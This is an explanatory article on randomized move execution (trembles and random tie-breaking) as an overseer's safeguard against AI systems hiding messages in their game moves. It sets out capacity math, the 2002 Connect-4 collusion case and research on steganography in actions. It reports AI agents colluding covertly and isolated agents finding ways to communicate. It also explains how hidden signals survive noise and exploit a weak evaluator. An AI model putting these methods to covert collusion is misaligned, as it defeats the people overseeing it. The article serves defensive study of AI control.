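# Randomizing the execution of AI-chosen moves to limit covert signaling

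## How a choice between moves can carry a hidden message

Randomized execution is a proposed safeguard to keep AI systems in a contest from passing secret messages to their AI opponents. Trusted software takes the move an AI has chosen, adds an element of chance, and then plays a move on the AI's behalf.

When a player has several equally good moves, its choice among them can carry a message without weakening its play. The choice might stand for yes or no, ally or stranger, or a digit of a password. Security engineers call this a covert channel, meaning one that carries information although nobody built it to. Direct tests of randomized execution on current AI systems are scarce, and the arguments for and against it rest mostly on theorems, arithmetic, measurements in games, and what economists and engineers have learned from auctions, pricing and computers that leak information.

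### Sender, receiver and overseer

Steganography is the practice of hiding the existence of a message. *Steganography in Game Actions* (Chang and Echizen, 2024) illustrates it with a standard story from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Two accomplices in widely separated cells may exchange messages only through the warden's agents, so they must hide any plan inside a message that looks harmless.

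In a contest between two AIs, the *sender* is the AI that hides a message in its moves, and the *receiver* is the AI on the opposing side that reads it. The *overseer* plays the warden's role and consists of the people on one side who want to stop the signaling, along with the software they trust. The overseer has a harder job than a prison warden, who can always stop the mail, because each side has to see the other's moves. A chess player has to see the opponent's move to answer it, a negotiator has to hear the offer, and a bidder in an open auction has to see the standing bids. Because those bids were visible, bidders for radio spectrum could put coded messages in theirs.

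*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which opponents gain from communicating. If two agents reach their main goals better by colluding and are penalized only when caught, hidden collusion scores higher than both honest play and open collusion. Optimization toward a badly specified objective is enough to produce this, even without intent to deceive. In a single game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the score alone cannot satisfy the condition, so the motive has to come from outside the game, such as from a longer series of games or an interest the two AIs share against the people who run them. Supposedly separate agents have already coordinated in practice. METR, an AI evaluation organization, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with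 outside help, that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate in July 2026, though they used shared software rather than moves in a contest.

Two familiar precautions against hidden messages don't prevent an AI from sending one through its choice of moves. The first is to have a second program rewrite every text before it reaches the other side. This destroys codes that depend on the choice of words, but the rewriter has to preserve meaning, so it also preserves any message coded in the meaning. Motwani and colleagues judge paraphrasing insufficient for this reason. The content of a move lies almost entirely in its meaning, so a rewriter can't replace one chess move with another without changing the game. The second precaution is to run the two AIs on separate machines, without common files or memory. This closes some routes, and organizers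 can close others. For example, they can release every move after the same fixed interval so that the delay before it can't carry a message. But the other AI still receives each move exactly as the sender played it.

Under randomized execution, the sender submits an *intended move* to the *executor*, a component that the overseer trusts and the sender cannot alter. The executor applies a fixed rule that includes a random draw, then carries out the resulting *executed move*. The receiver sees only the executed move. Depending on the rule, the two moves may match almost always or only occasionally. Expressing how much signaling a rule removes as a number requires three quantities from information theory.

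### Counting what a move can carry

Claude Shannon founded information theory with a paper of 1948, and used the term entropy, as Quanta Magazine recounts, for the amount of information in a variable. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a player makes move $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the entropy of the move is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

The entropy of a choice among $n$ equally likely moves is $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 1 bit for two moves, 2 bits for four, and 3 bits for eight. Entropy is lower when the player favors some moves over others. A player who picks the left-hand move nine times in ten and the right-hand move otherwise has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an onlooker can usually guess the move. Entropy also limits how much a move can signal, since a move can convey only what the receiver could not already predict. A sender who can choose freely among $n$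 equally good moves, using a code that the receiver knows, reaches this limit and sends $\log_2 n$ bits.

Mutual information handles the cases in which the observation is only a clue. It is the uncertainty about one quantity that disappears, on average, when somebody observes another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y),$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with umbrellas. Alice always consults an unrealistically reliable weather station, so a neighbor who sees her umbrella knows whether it will rain. Bob guesses from the clouds, and his umbrella is some evidence. Charlie does not mind getting wet, and his is none. With rain on half of all days, Alice's umbrella gives 1 bit about the weather and Charlie's gives 0. If Bob is right nine days in ten,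 rain or shine, his gives $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. Being right 90 percent of the time is thus worth a little over half of being right always.

If the executed move depends on the hidden message only through the intended move, it can't reveal more about the message than the intended move does. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information that Sokota and colleagues also use. An executor therefore can't make the leak worse by adding chance, and most kinds of chance will reduce it. The theorem requires the executor's random draws to be independent of the message and the intended move, so the guarantee fails if the sender can foresee the draws.

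Channel capacity, the last of the three, concerns long runs of moves. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025) treat an agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and the states an observer then sees as the output. A code that conveys $k$ bits in $n$ moves has rate $k/n$. A rate is achievable if there are codes of that rate whose chance of being misread approaches zero as $n$ grows. Capacity is the upper limit of the achievable rates. When the same position keeps recurring, capacity equals the largest mutual information between input and output that the sender can achieve by adjusting how often it plays each move. Wu and colleagues prove a corresponding formula for environments whose state changes from move to move.

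Four equally good moves that always arrive intact therefore have a capacity of 2 bits per move. If the sender instead has two moves and a fault swaps them one time in ten, capacity falls from 1 bit per move to 0.53, by the same arithmetic as for Bob's umbrella. A thousand moves could then deliver around 530 bits almost without error, and no code could do much better. This near-perfect reliability appears only over long runs, so ten moves would not dependably deliver a five-bit message. A short message can still get through a low-capacity channel with some risk of error, which a receiver may accept.

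### A position with five moves

Moves are seldom equally good, so a sender usually has to play some weaker moves to signal. Wu and colleagues find that, in general, capacity may fall as the agent is required to earn more reward. A small example shows how much this tradeoff can vary. A position has five legal moves, A to E, whose probabilities of leading to a win are 0.52, 0.52, 0.515, 0.51 and 0.40. The table shows the calculated results for a sender that spreads its choices evenly over the best two, three, four or five moves.

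| Moves in use | Bits per choice | Average win probability | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.520 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.520 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1.58 | 0.518 | 0.17 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 0.516 | 0.38 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2.32 | 0.493 | 2.70 |

Sending the first bit loses nothing. The second bit loses less than 0.4 percentage points, and the last third of a bit loses more than two points, because E is a bad move and choosing evenly among the five moves means playing it one time in five. A subtler sender could send 2.11 bits for a loss of 0.62 points by playing E about once in 42 choices and slightly favoring the better moves among the rest. This refinement matters little, because the four good moves can carry up to 2 bits with almost no loss and E adds hardly anything.

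Game results would not readily expose the sender either. If a position like this came up once per game, the win rate would fall from 52 percent to about 51.6. An overseer who knew the 52 percent exactly and looked only at results would need about 70,000 games before the difference reached two standard errors. The example also favors the overseer by treating the win probabilities as known. An evaluation program whose errors are larger than one percentage point cannot reliably tell A from D.

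Experiments in simple simulated tasks show that a program can signal through its moves with little or no loss in performance. Sokota and colleagues had a program send black-and-white pictures through its play in Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and in the video game Pong. The pictures were 16 by 16 pixels and 22 by 22 pixels, or 256 and 484 bits. With suitable settings, the receiver recovered every pixel and the sender still got the highest possible expected score. The researchers gave the receiver considerable help by letting it see the whole record of play and know the sender's starting policy, meaning the probabilities with which the sender would ordinarily pick each action.

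Sokota and colleagues prove that, averaged over all messages, a sender using this method acts with exactly its ordinary probabilities, so an overseer can't expect to catch it by checking how often it plays each move. A sender that repeated one message over and over could still drift from those probabilities. In *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness*, Chen and Gündüz (2026) prove that a sender can keep the ordinary probabilities, and therefore the expected reward, for every single message, while the receiver can still read the message with an error rate that approaches zero as the record grows longer. The sender and receiver must share a source of random numbers that the overseer lacks, and the ordinary policy must itself be random in places. In three small simulated environments, with up to 1,000 states, the share of messages received in full approached 100% after about 40 to 50 steps.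 It therefore matters a great deal who makes the random choices between equal moves, because an AI that makes them itself can hide messages in them without leaving a statistical trace.

### The Connect-4 contest of 2002

Long before these theorems, a research group used such a channel to win a contest. Murdoch and Zieliński (2004) describe their group's win in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*. The contest was a winter programming competition held by the Cambridge University Computing Society in 2002. The entries played Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping tokens into a grid of seven columns and six rows, each trying to get four in a line.

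The organizers had changed one rule to let players pass instead of placing a token. They did not foresee that nobody could then force a win, while a careful program could always hold a draw. In the league stage, a program earned two points for winning a match and one for drawing it. Against competent opposition, a program could therefore rank above the others only if some opponents lost on purpose. Three members of the group entered ten programs each. Most of the thirty played for a draw against outsiders and deliberately lost to the programs the group wanted to promote.

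To lose to an ally on purpose, a program had to work out during the game whether its opponent was one. The rules did not allow overt communication but did not explicitly prohibit collusion between opponents. Each program received only the number of its opponent's move, in a format with no room for anything extra. Timing was unreliable as a signal because the organizers planned to run the final stages live and might disturb the intervals between moves. The programs therefore recognized one another by the pattern of their choices among moves that did not affect the outcome. They decided whether the opponent was an ally after ten moves, when it was still possible to lose deliberately.

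After those ten moves, between 960 and 5,760 sequences of equivalent moves were possible, depending on which programs were playing. That is 9.9 to 12.5 bits, or about one bit per move, in a children's game where both sides were playing for a draw. The group needed only one bit, to signal ally or not, and used the remaining capacity to guard against mistakes. An outsider that followed the same drawing strategy and chose evenly among its equivalent moves would pass for an ally at most about once in 960 games. No program in the group lost a game unless its authors had intended it to.

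The group's programs took the first six places out of 43. The two favorites scored 142 points each, and the best program from outside the group scored 99. Only the top five advanced to the knockout stage, so every program in it belonged to the group.

The contest is good evidence about the capacity and reliability of such signaling but poor evidence about what AI systems will do on their own, because people devised the plan, agreed on the code beforehand and wrote it into every program. The organizers and other entrants also weren't looking for hidden signals. Later work has replaced part of the human planning with learning. Chang and Echizen trained simulated agents to reach a goal in a labyrinth by routes that an observer program, trained alongside them, could tell apart, so that each agent's route came to stand for a symbol. The researchers set the reward that produced this code but did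 not design the code itself.

### How suspicion changes the amount

An overseer who expects signaling can narrow the sender's choice by treating some moves as suspect. Ritchey and Rego (2012), in *Covert Channels in Combinatorial Games*, studied how much this limits signaling in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to analyze exhaustively. They found that even an overseer who insists on perfect play cannot reduce the channel's capacity to zero. A poster with the same title (Ritchey and Rego, 2013) gives the average capacity for X, who moves first, and for O under three rules about what counts as suspicious.

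| What the observer treats as suspicious | X, bits per game | O, bits per game |
|---|---|---|
| A stupid move | 7.455 | 6.650 |
| Any move that is not optimal | 7.489 | 4.326 |
| A degree of optimal play outside set bounds | 7.644 | 5.429 |

Banning weak moves reduces O's capacity by about a third and has no measurable effect on X's, probably because X has more good moves to choose from. All nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play correctly, so a perfect X can choose freely among them and send $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, with its first token. A perfect O has to answer threats. If X opens in a corner, O must take the center to avoid losing, so its move carries no information. The effect of a ban therefore depends on how many good moves the position leaves, which the overseer cannot control.

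Longer games can hide far more information than tic-tac-toe, which ends within nine moves. In *Generative Steganography Based on the Construction of Chinese Chess Record* (2025), a self-taught program of the AlphaZero type hid 2 to 5 bits per move and an average of 413 bits per game, with games usually lasting 60 to 120 moves. The program played both sides, so a sender who controlled only one would have about half that capacity. Hiding many of those bits also required weaker moves. The chosen settings allowed moves that worsened the predicted result by up to 0.2 on average, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Capacity fell considerably when the settings required sounder play.

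The Chinese chess paper adds that a nearly perfect player, almost certain of its best move every time, would have no capacity to send hidden messages. The tic-tac-toe result shows a limit to that reasoning. Greater skill removes choices that existed only because the player couldn't tell a good move from a slightly worse one, but two moves that both lead to a draw are equal for a player of any strength.

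Perfect play can also be a reason for suspicion when the player is supposed to be human. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Tic-Tac-Stego*, Ritchey and Rego recorded 18,990 moves by people and built three detectors to distinguish human games from games with hidden content. They found that people do not play optimally, even at tic-tac-toe. An overseer of AI systems cannot treat perfect play as suspicious, because the overseer wants the systems to play perfectly.

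## Replacing some moves with random ones

The simplest executor usually plays the move it receives but occasionally plays a random legal move instead. Each random draw is called a *tremble*, and its probability is the *tremble rate*. If an overseer sets the rate at 20 percent, about one move in five will be made without the AI's judgment, but the receiver can no longer be sure that any particular move is the one the sender chose.

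### Selten's trembling hand

The idea of a trembling player comes from the economist Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. This condition barely constrains what a strategy prescribes for situations that never arise, so a strategy can include moves that would be foolish if those situations did arise. To fix this, Selten assumed that every player sometimes makes an unintended move, which gives every situation at least a small chance of arising.

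For example, suppose two players each choose left or right, and each gets one point if both choose left and nothing otherwise. If both plan to go right, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though both score nothing. Now suppose each player accidentally makes the other move with probability $\varepsilon$. An opponent who plans to go right will sometimes go left, and a player can then score only by going left too. Planning to go left is therefore better however small $\varepsilon$ is, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which both players plan to go left.

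*The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) gives the formal version. A set of strategies is $\varepsilon$-perfect if every available choice has a positive probability and any choice with probability above $\varepsilon$ is a best reply to what the others are doing. A trembling hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of such sets as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one if the players remember everything they have seen and done. Theorists still use small amounts of noise this way. For example, *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) uses noise to choose among equilibria in a class of games with very large populations.

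Selten's trembles exist only in the analysis, where their probability shrinks to zero, whereas an executor really does replace moves, at a fixed rate that the overseer chooses. A rate near zero would be useless against signaling, because a receiver who sees one altered move in a million can read the rest as before. A fixed rate also changes which moves are best. At a rate of 20 percent, a plan that needs five exact moves in a row succeeds only about a third of the time, so a player who knows the rate should prefer positions in which a slip does little harm. *Approximate Truth of Perfectness* (2012) describes an economics experiment that tested Selten's own example game at three fixed levels of perturbation, though it studied how people reason about equilibria rather than secret messages.

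### From intended move to executed move

The procedure has four steps.

1. Before the contest, the overseer fixes the tremble rate $\varepsilon$ and the set of moves from which the executor will draw. In the plainest version the set contains every legal move.
2. On its turn, the sender submits an intended move, and the executor checks that it is legal.
3. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the executor keeps the intended move. Otherwise it discards the move and picks one from the set, giving each the same chance.
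4. The executor plays the result without telling the receiver whether it made a random draw.

A random draw can land on the move that the sender wanted anyway, so the executor alters fewer moves than the tremble rate suggests. If the set contains $M$ moves, the probability that the executed move differs from the intended one is

$$e = \varepsilon\,\frac{M-1}{M}.$$

With four moves to choose from and a tremble rate $\varepsilon$ of 20 percent, the executor alters a share $e$ of 15 percent of moves. Some published results give $\varepsilon$ and others give $e$. With only two moves to choose from, $\varepsilon$ is twice $e$.

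### How many bits a tremble removes

Suppose a position has only $M$ moves, all equally good. If the sender intends one of them, the receiver sees that move with probability $1-e$ and each of the other moves with probability $e/(M-1)$. Information theorists call this a symmetric channel because the noise affects every input in the same way.

Its capacity follows from the definition of mutual information. Let $X$ be the intended move and $Y$ the executed one. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so

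$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the executed move that remains for somebody who already knows the intended one. The executor's random draw is its only source, and it has the same size whichever move the sender picks:

$$H(Y\mid X) = h(e) + e\,\log_2(M-1),$$

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

Here $h(e)$ measures the doubt about whether the executor altered the move, and the other part measures the doubt about which move it played if it did. The sender can influence only $H(Y)$, which cannot exceed $\log_2 M$. It reaches that maximum by intending all $M$ moves equally often, because the executed moves are then equally frequent too. The capacity is therefore

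$$C = \log_2 M - h(e) - e\,\log_2(M-1).$$

With four moves and a tremble rate of 20 percent, the formula gives $2 - 0.61 - 0.24 = 1.15$ bits per move. The table applies it to other rates. The last column assumes that the receiver can tell which moves were random draws. The receiver would then ignore those and read the rest without error, which leaves $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 M$ bits per move.

| Tremble rate | Share of moves altered | Bits per move | Bits per move if the receiver can spot random draws |
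|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 3.75% | 1.71 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 15% | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Each percentage point added to the tremble rate removes less capacity than the one before. A rate of 5 percent alters fewer than one move in 25 but removes about 15 percent of the capacity, because the receiver now has to doubt every move. Halving the capacity takes a rate of about 25 percent, and some capacity remains until the rate reaches 100 percent, when the AI no longer chooses any moves.

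The last column shows how much the benefit depends on the receiver's uncertainty about which moves are random. At a rate of 20 percent, trembles remove 0.85 bits if the receiver cannot recognize them and only 0.40 if it can. An overseer therefore loses more than half of the benefit if the receiver can recognize trembles, either because the executor announces them or because they look out of place on the board.

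These figures are calculations for a single kind of position that keeps recurring. In a real game, the number of good moves changes from turn to turn, so an overseer would have to apply the formula to each position and add the results to get a rough total.

### What blunders add

Random moves often look out of place. For example, in the previous section's position with five legal moves, A to D have winning chances of 0.52, 0.52, 0.515 and 0.51, while E is a blunder at 0.40. A sender that picks each of the four good moves equally often sends 2 bits per choice when nothing interferes.

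Now suppose that, with probability 0.2, the executor replaces the intended move with a random draw from all five legal moves. Each intended move is then played with probability 0.84, and each of the other four with probability 0.04. The executed moves have an entropy of 2.16 bits, of which 0.95 is the executor's own noise, so about 1.21 bits of the signal survive. That is more than the 1.15 bits that survive with four moves, even though the executor now alters slightly more moves, because this sender never intends E. When the receiver sees E, it knows the move was random and ignores it, so the blunder erases part of the message but doesn't mislead the receiver.

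The blunder is also what makes the tremble expensive. An honest player would intend A every time. Under the tremble its expected chance of winning falls by

$$0.04 \times (0 + 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.120) = 0.0054,$$

or a little over half a percentage point. E accounts for 0.0048 of this, which is eight-ninths of the cost. (A sender that already spreads its choices loses slightly less, just under 0.005, because its average was lower to begin with.)

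If the executor leaves E out of the draw, the penalty to the honest player drops to 0.075 percentage points and the surviving signal drops to 1.15 bits. Adding bad moves to the draw raises both. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical position with the same four good moves and 26 blunders as bad as E. This is closer to chess, where most legal moves in a typical position are poor.

| Moves in the random draw | Bits surviving out of 2 | Cost to an honest player, in percentage points |
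|---|---|---|
| Four good moves | 1.15 | 0.075 |
| Four good moves and one blunder | 1.21 | 0.54 |
| Four good moves and 26 blunders | 1.49 | 2.09 |

When the random draw includes 26 blunders, replacing moves weakens play almost four times as much as in the five-move position and removes about a third less of the signal. These figures assume that the sender intends only good moves. If it also intended E, it could get 1.37 bits through in the five-move position, but it would weaken its own play.

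Roger Myerson addressed a related problem in game theory when he refined Selten's concept. Selten's definition allows a disastrous slip to be as likely as a harmless one. Myerson assumed instead that players make damaging mistakes much less often than minor ones. An executor that draws evenly from all legal moves makes harmful moves as likely as harmless ones, and most of its random moves hurt its own side and do little to hide signals.

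### Signals that need an exact match

Capacity describes signaling over long runs of moves, but a sender may only want to identify itself to an ally. The simplest way is to play an agreed pattern of moves, as the allied programs did to recognize one another in the 2002 Connect-4 contest. Trembles can badly disrupt this method if the receiver accepts only the complete pattern.

Suppose a pattern consists of ten moves, each a choice between two equally good options, and the tremble rate is 20 percent. A random replacement matches the original move half the time, so the executor changes each move with probability 10 percent. All ten moves stay unchanged with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, so the receiver would fail to recognize its ally in nearly two games out of three.

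The receiver can make up for most of this by accepting a pattern with a few errors. If it accepts any sequence that matches in at least eight places out of ten, it recognizes the ally 93 percent of the time. However, this also causes more false alarms. An outsider choosing evenly between the options would match all ten moves about once in a thousand games, but would match at least eight about once in 18. A longer pattern reduces both kinds of error. With 30 moves and a threshold of 23 matches, the receiver recognizes the ally 99 percent of the time and mistakes an outsider for an ally about once in 380 games. If it required all 30 moves to match, it would recognize the ally only 4 percent of the time.

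Trembles therefore defeat a carelessly designed recognition signal and mostly delay a careful one. The delay can still help the overseer. In the Connect-4 contest, a signal three times as long might have ended too late for a program to lose on purpose.

A sender also gets feedback, because it must continue from the position that the executor produced. It can see which of its moves were changed and adjust the rest of the message. This makes good short codes easier to find, although it does not raise the capacity of a channel whose noise is independent from one use to the next. In their experiments on signaling through actions, Wu and colleagues found that codes that adapted to earlier outcomes produced far fewer errors than codes that did not.

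### Images sent through noisy Cartpole and Pong

In the closest experiment to a trembling executor, Sokota and colleagues (2022) added noise to the tasks through which their program sent pictures. With a set probability, the environment replaced the sender's intended action with a random one, and the receiver saw only the action carried out. The researchers meant this "actuator noise" to represent transmission errors, not to stop the message, but the executor follows the same rule.

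The researchers' coding method matched possible messages to actions so that each action gave the receiver as much information as the sender's ordinary action probabilities allowed. The sender had only two actions in each task, left and right in Cartpole and up and down in Pong. Neither action was redundant, so the sender couldn't hide a message in a choice between equivalent actions. The researchers tried several noise levels and settings for how strongly the sender favored its score over random play, and averaged the results over ten runs.

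Without noise, both the picture and the score were perfect in Cartpole and Pong. When the environment replaced 5 percent of actions with random ones, the Cartpole score stayed at its maximum, but the picture began to pick up errors, which were hard to see at one setting. In Pong the picture still arrived perfectly, but the sender won only about 80 percent of its games. Performance in both tasks kept declining as the noise increased, and at 50 percent the sender could neither play adequately nor transmit a clear picture.

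The researchers' explanation was that a random action does more harm in Pong than in Cartpole, and that Pong has more room for a message. The Pong result at 5 percent is bad for an overseer on both counts, because the noise made the player lose about a fifth of its games and removed none of the 484-bit picture. A short game with few decisions might behave more like Cartpole, where the noise damaged the message before it hurt play.

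The failure at 50 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. By the capacity formula, a free choice between two actions can still carry 0.19 bits at that tremble rate, compared with 0.83 at 5 percent. An ideal code could in principle send the 256-bit Cartpole picture in about 1,400 freely chosen actions. The coding method was not designed for noise, and Sokota and colleagues note that one of its mathematical guarantees no longer holds when the environment replaces actions. The result therefore shows where one early method broke down in records of limited length, but not how a better code would perform.

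### Later tests with noise

Researchers have since built codes that cope with noise, mostly to make communication through actions work. In *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck*, Ebrahimi, Chen and Khisti (2024) extended the 2022 method to a noisy grid where the sender had to reach a goal while conveying one of 512 messages. They varied how randomly the sender moved and how much of the message the sender received at each step. When the sender moved more randomly, the receiver identified the message in fewer steps, but the sender took longer to reach the goal. The experiment shows that signaling can work in a noisy setting, but it doesn't show how much signaling the noise removed, because they did not report results for different amounts of noise.

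Wu and colleagues came closer to such a measurement with a game in which a board slides along the bottom of a small grid to catch falling balls. When the board always moved as directed, the sender could deliver one bit every five steps without error, and its average reward fell only from 1.66 to 1.5. When one sideways move in five failed, the sender had to signal more slowly to be equally reliable. In another game, a robot collected goods on a 16-square map, and any movement had a 20 percent chance of producing an extra, unintended step. Despite this noise, the sender could still deliver one bit every five steps without error, but its average reward fell sharply, from 0.753 to 0.45. It lost less reward if it accepted some errors.

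The same researchers also found that a slower code reduces errors. Their third game used a wheel that failed to turn on 20 percent of spins. When the sender spread a 12-bit message over 24 spins, the receiver misread about 1.2 percent of the bits. Over 60 spins, the error rate fell to 0.003 percent.

Chen and Gündüz (2026) ran the most recent test. In one task, the sender managed a battery by choosing among five charging and discharging rates. The environment applied the chosen rate 80 percent of the time and otherwise shifted it one step up or down. The receiver saw only the resulting states, but here too it decoded nearly every message within about 50 steps. In a taxi task, decoding accuracy fell as the taxi slipped sideways more often, as expected if the slips act as channel noise.

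None of these environments replaced actions exactly as an executor would. In the battery task, errors stayed close to the command, so an altered action still hinted at the intended one. A uniformly random replacement gives no such hint, so it should disrupt signaling more than the same amount of noise did in that task. The receivers also only observed, while an opponent in a contest plays its own side of the game and affects which positions come up.

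Chen and Gündüz's proof that errors vanish over a long record extends to uniform trembles. The proof mainly requires that the sender's ordinary policy keeps returning to every state and that, in at least one state, it chooses at random between actions that lead to different distributions of outcomes. A uniform tremble at any rate below 100 percent brings those distributions closer together without making them equal, so the second condition still holds. A game that ends after 40 moves may not provide a long enough record, but a series of games between the same two AIs might.

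Keeping the tremble rate secret would not protect the overseer much either. Chen and Gündüz also tested senders and receivers that had only an estimate of how their environment behaved. The receiver could still read the messages when the estimate was noticeably wrong, and its accuracy still rose as the record got longer.

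## Choosing at random among nearly equal moves

On most turns, occasional trembles don't affect the sender's choice between equal moves, and they sometimes cause blunders. Random tie-breaking is more selective. The AI still decides whether to play a good move, but on every turn the executor picks at random which good move to play.

### How the draw works

The design needs an *independent evaluator*, a source of move values that the sender cannot influence. In chess, this could be an ordinary chess program that the overseer runs. The overseer also sets a *margin*, the largest difference in value that counts as negligible. Each turn has five steps.

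1. The sender submits an intended move.
2. The evaluator estimates the value of every legal move without knowing what the sender submitted.
3. The executor forms the *near-tie set*, which contains the best move and every other move whose estimated value lies within the margin of it.
4. If the intended move is in the set, the executor draws a member of the set at random and plays it. The intended move gets no better odds than the others.
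5. If the intended move is outside the set, the executor either overrules the AI or accepts the weaker move, depending on a rule that the overseer has fixed in advance.

In the earlier position with five legal moves, a margin of 0.01 puts A, B, C and D in the near-tie set and leaves out E, the blunder at 0.40. All four good submissions now lead to the same draw, so the executed move reveals nothing about which one the sender preferred, and the 2 bits that a free choice among them could carry fall to exactly zero. An honest player, who would otherwise always play A, loses

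$$0.52 - \frac{0.52+0.52+0.515+0.51}{4} = 0.00375,$$

or 0.375 percentage points. A 20 percent tremble over all five moves costs 0.54 points and lets 1.21 bits through, so random tie-breaking is better on both counts. A tremble that draws only from the four good moves is cheaper, at 0.075 points, but it leaves 1.15 bits.

Drawing the move at random gives up 0.375 points, the same amount a sender loses by spreading its messages evenly over the four moves. In both cases each move appears a quarter of the time, so an observer who counted moves could not tell the two records apart. With the draw, however, the move depends on the overseer's random numbers instead of the sender's message.

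A random draw can therefore block signals that a ban on bad moves lets through. The perfect-play rule that Ritchey and Rego studied in tic-tac-toe still lets the sender choose among perfect moves, but an executor that draws among those moves removes that choice. The draw would also have disrupted the recognition signal in the 2002 Connect-4 contest. Murdoch and Zieliński explain that a sender can number its equivalent moves, for example by column, and use a generator with a secret key to pick one. An ally with the same key then knows which move to expect. If an executor had drawn the column instead, allies would have matched the expected sequence no more often than outsiders did.

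Chang and Echizen define such an intermediary broadly as someone who alters a sender's actions to cause as many decoding errors as possible while keeping the actions close to optimal. The near-tie set is one way to define "close." *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) provides some evidence that outside randomness removes the signal for current language models. Models from four families played strategic games in which they could see numbers. Numbers generated by other agents affected their play, but random numbers presented in the same way had no such effect in one-shot games and only a chance-level effect in repeated ones. The numbers were separate from the moves, so the experiment resembles the executor's draw but does not test it.

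### Paying to signal with a worse move

If the overseer overrules every submission outside the near-tie set, the executed move never depends on what the AI submits, so the signaling stops completely. But the AI then contributes nothing to the play. An overseer who uses the AI because it is stronger than the evaluator will sometimes want it to play a move that the evaluator rates poorly, such as a sacrifice whose benefit comes much later.

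A more lenient rule sorts the leftover moves into classes. The best remaining move and any others within the margin of it form the next class, and this repeats until every move is in a class. The executor picks at random from the class that contains the intended move. With $k$ classes, a sender can convey at most $\log_2 k$ bits per move, and it has to play worse moves to do so.

At a margin of 0.01, the five-move position has two classes, one with A to D and one with only E. To send a full bit, the sender must choose E half the time and so gives up 5.8 percentage points on average. It gave up nothing to send the same bit when it could choose between A and B. Playing E 11 percent of the time conveys half a bit and gives up 1.3 points, and playing it 1 percent of the time conveys 0.08 bits and gives up 0.12 points. A sender that needs to signal only once, or doesn't need to win, may accept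 giving up these points.

The margin determines how much value is lost through honest play and through signaling. The table shows the calculated results for four margins in the same position. The loss per bit signaled is measured relative to honest play under the same rule.

| Margin | Near-tie set | Cost to an honest player, in percentage points | Extra cost of sending one full bit, in percentage points |
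|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | A, B, C | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.375 | 5.8 |
| 0.12 | A, B, C, D, E | 2.7 | Impossible |

Widening the margin from 0.005 to 0.01 takes about a fifth of a point from an honest player and makes the sender give up almost 14 times as much per bit, because no move lies between D and E for the sender to use. Widening it to 0.12 ends the signaling but makes every player choose the blunder one time in five. The best margin ends at a gap in the moves' values. These gaps differ from position to position, so a fixed margin will often split a cluster of similar moves and leave the sender an only slightly worse alternative just below the cutoff. The overseer could instead have the executor look for the gap on each turn, provided that only the evaluator's numbers determine where it falls.

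### When the evaluator is unsure

All of this assumes the evaluator's values are right. In the example, D is exactly on the edge of the near-tie set. If the evaluator underrates D by a tenth of a percentage point, D drops out, and the loss a player must accept to signal one bit falls from 5.8 points to 0.42. If the evaluator overrates E by 11 points, E enters the set, and an honest player's loss rises from 0.375 points to 2.7.

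Even small errors can keep good moves out of the set. Suppose the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A margin of 0.01 would then include all four good moves less than one time in ten, partly because the executor measures the margin from the highest estimate, which is usually too high. A margin of 0.04 would include all four about 95 percent of the time and still exclude E. It would also include any move that is truly three points worse than the best, if the position had one.

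A sender that understands the game better than the evaluator can signal with moves that the evaluator wrongly places below the line, giving up little or no real chance of winning. The evaluator's weakness also hurts an honest AI. Suppose move A really wins 60 percent of the time, but only the AI can see why. If the evaluator rates it at 0.52 and the executor plays it only a quarter of the time, the average true chance of winning is 53.6 percent, a loss of 6.4 points. Random tie-breaking therefore suits contests in which the overseer has an evaluator about as strong as the AI, and it reduces the chance of winning most when the AI is far stronger than every program the overseer trusts.

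### Plans that take several moves

Some moves are good only as part of a plan. Suppose a player can attack on the left or on the right, the two attacks are equally promising, and each takes five moves in a row. After one step on the left, switching to the right may still be within the margin. If the executor picks a side at random each turn, it will pick the same side five times in a row in only one case out of 16. Otherwise, the player ends up with parts of two attacks, even though no single pick seemed much worse than the alternative.

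With perfectly accurate values, the expected loss over a game is at most the margin multiplied by the number of turns. A margin of 0.01 over 40 turns still allows a loss of up to 40 percentage points. With an imperfect evaluator, the loss can exceed this limit, because the value it gives the first step of an attack may depend on the same player finishing the attack.

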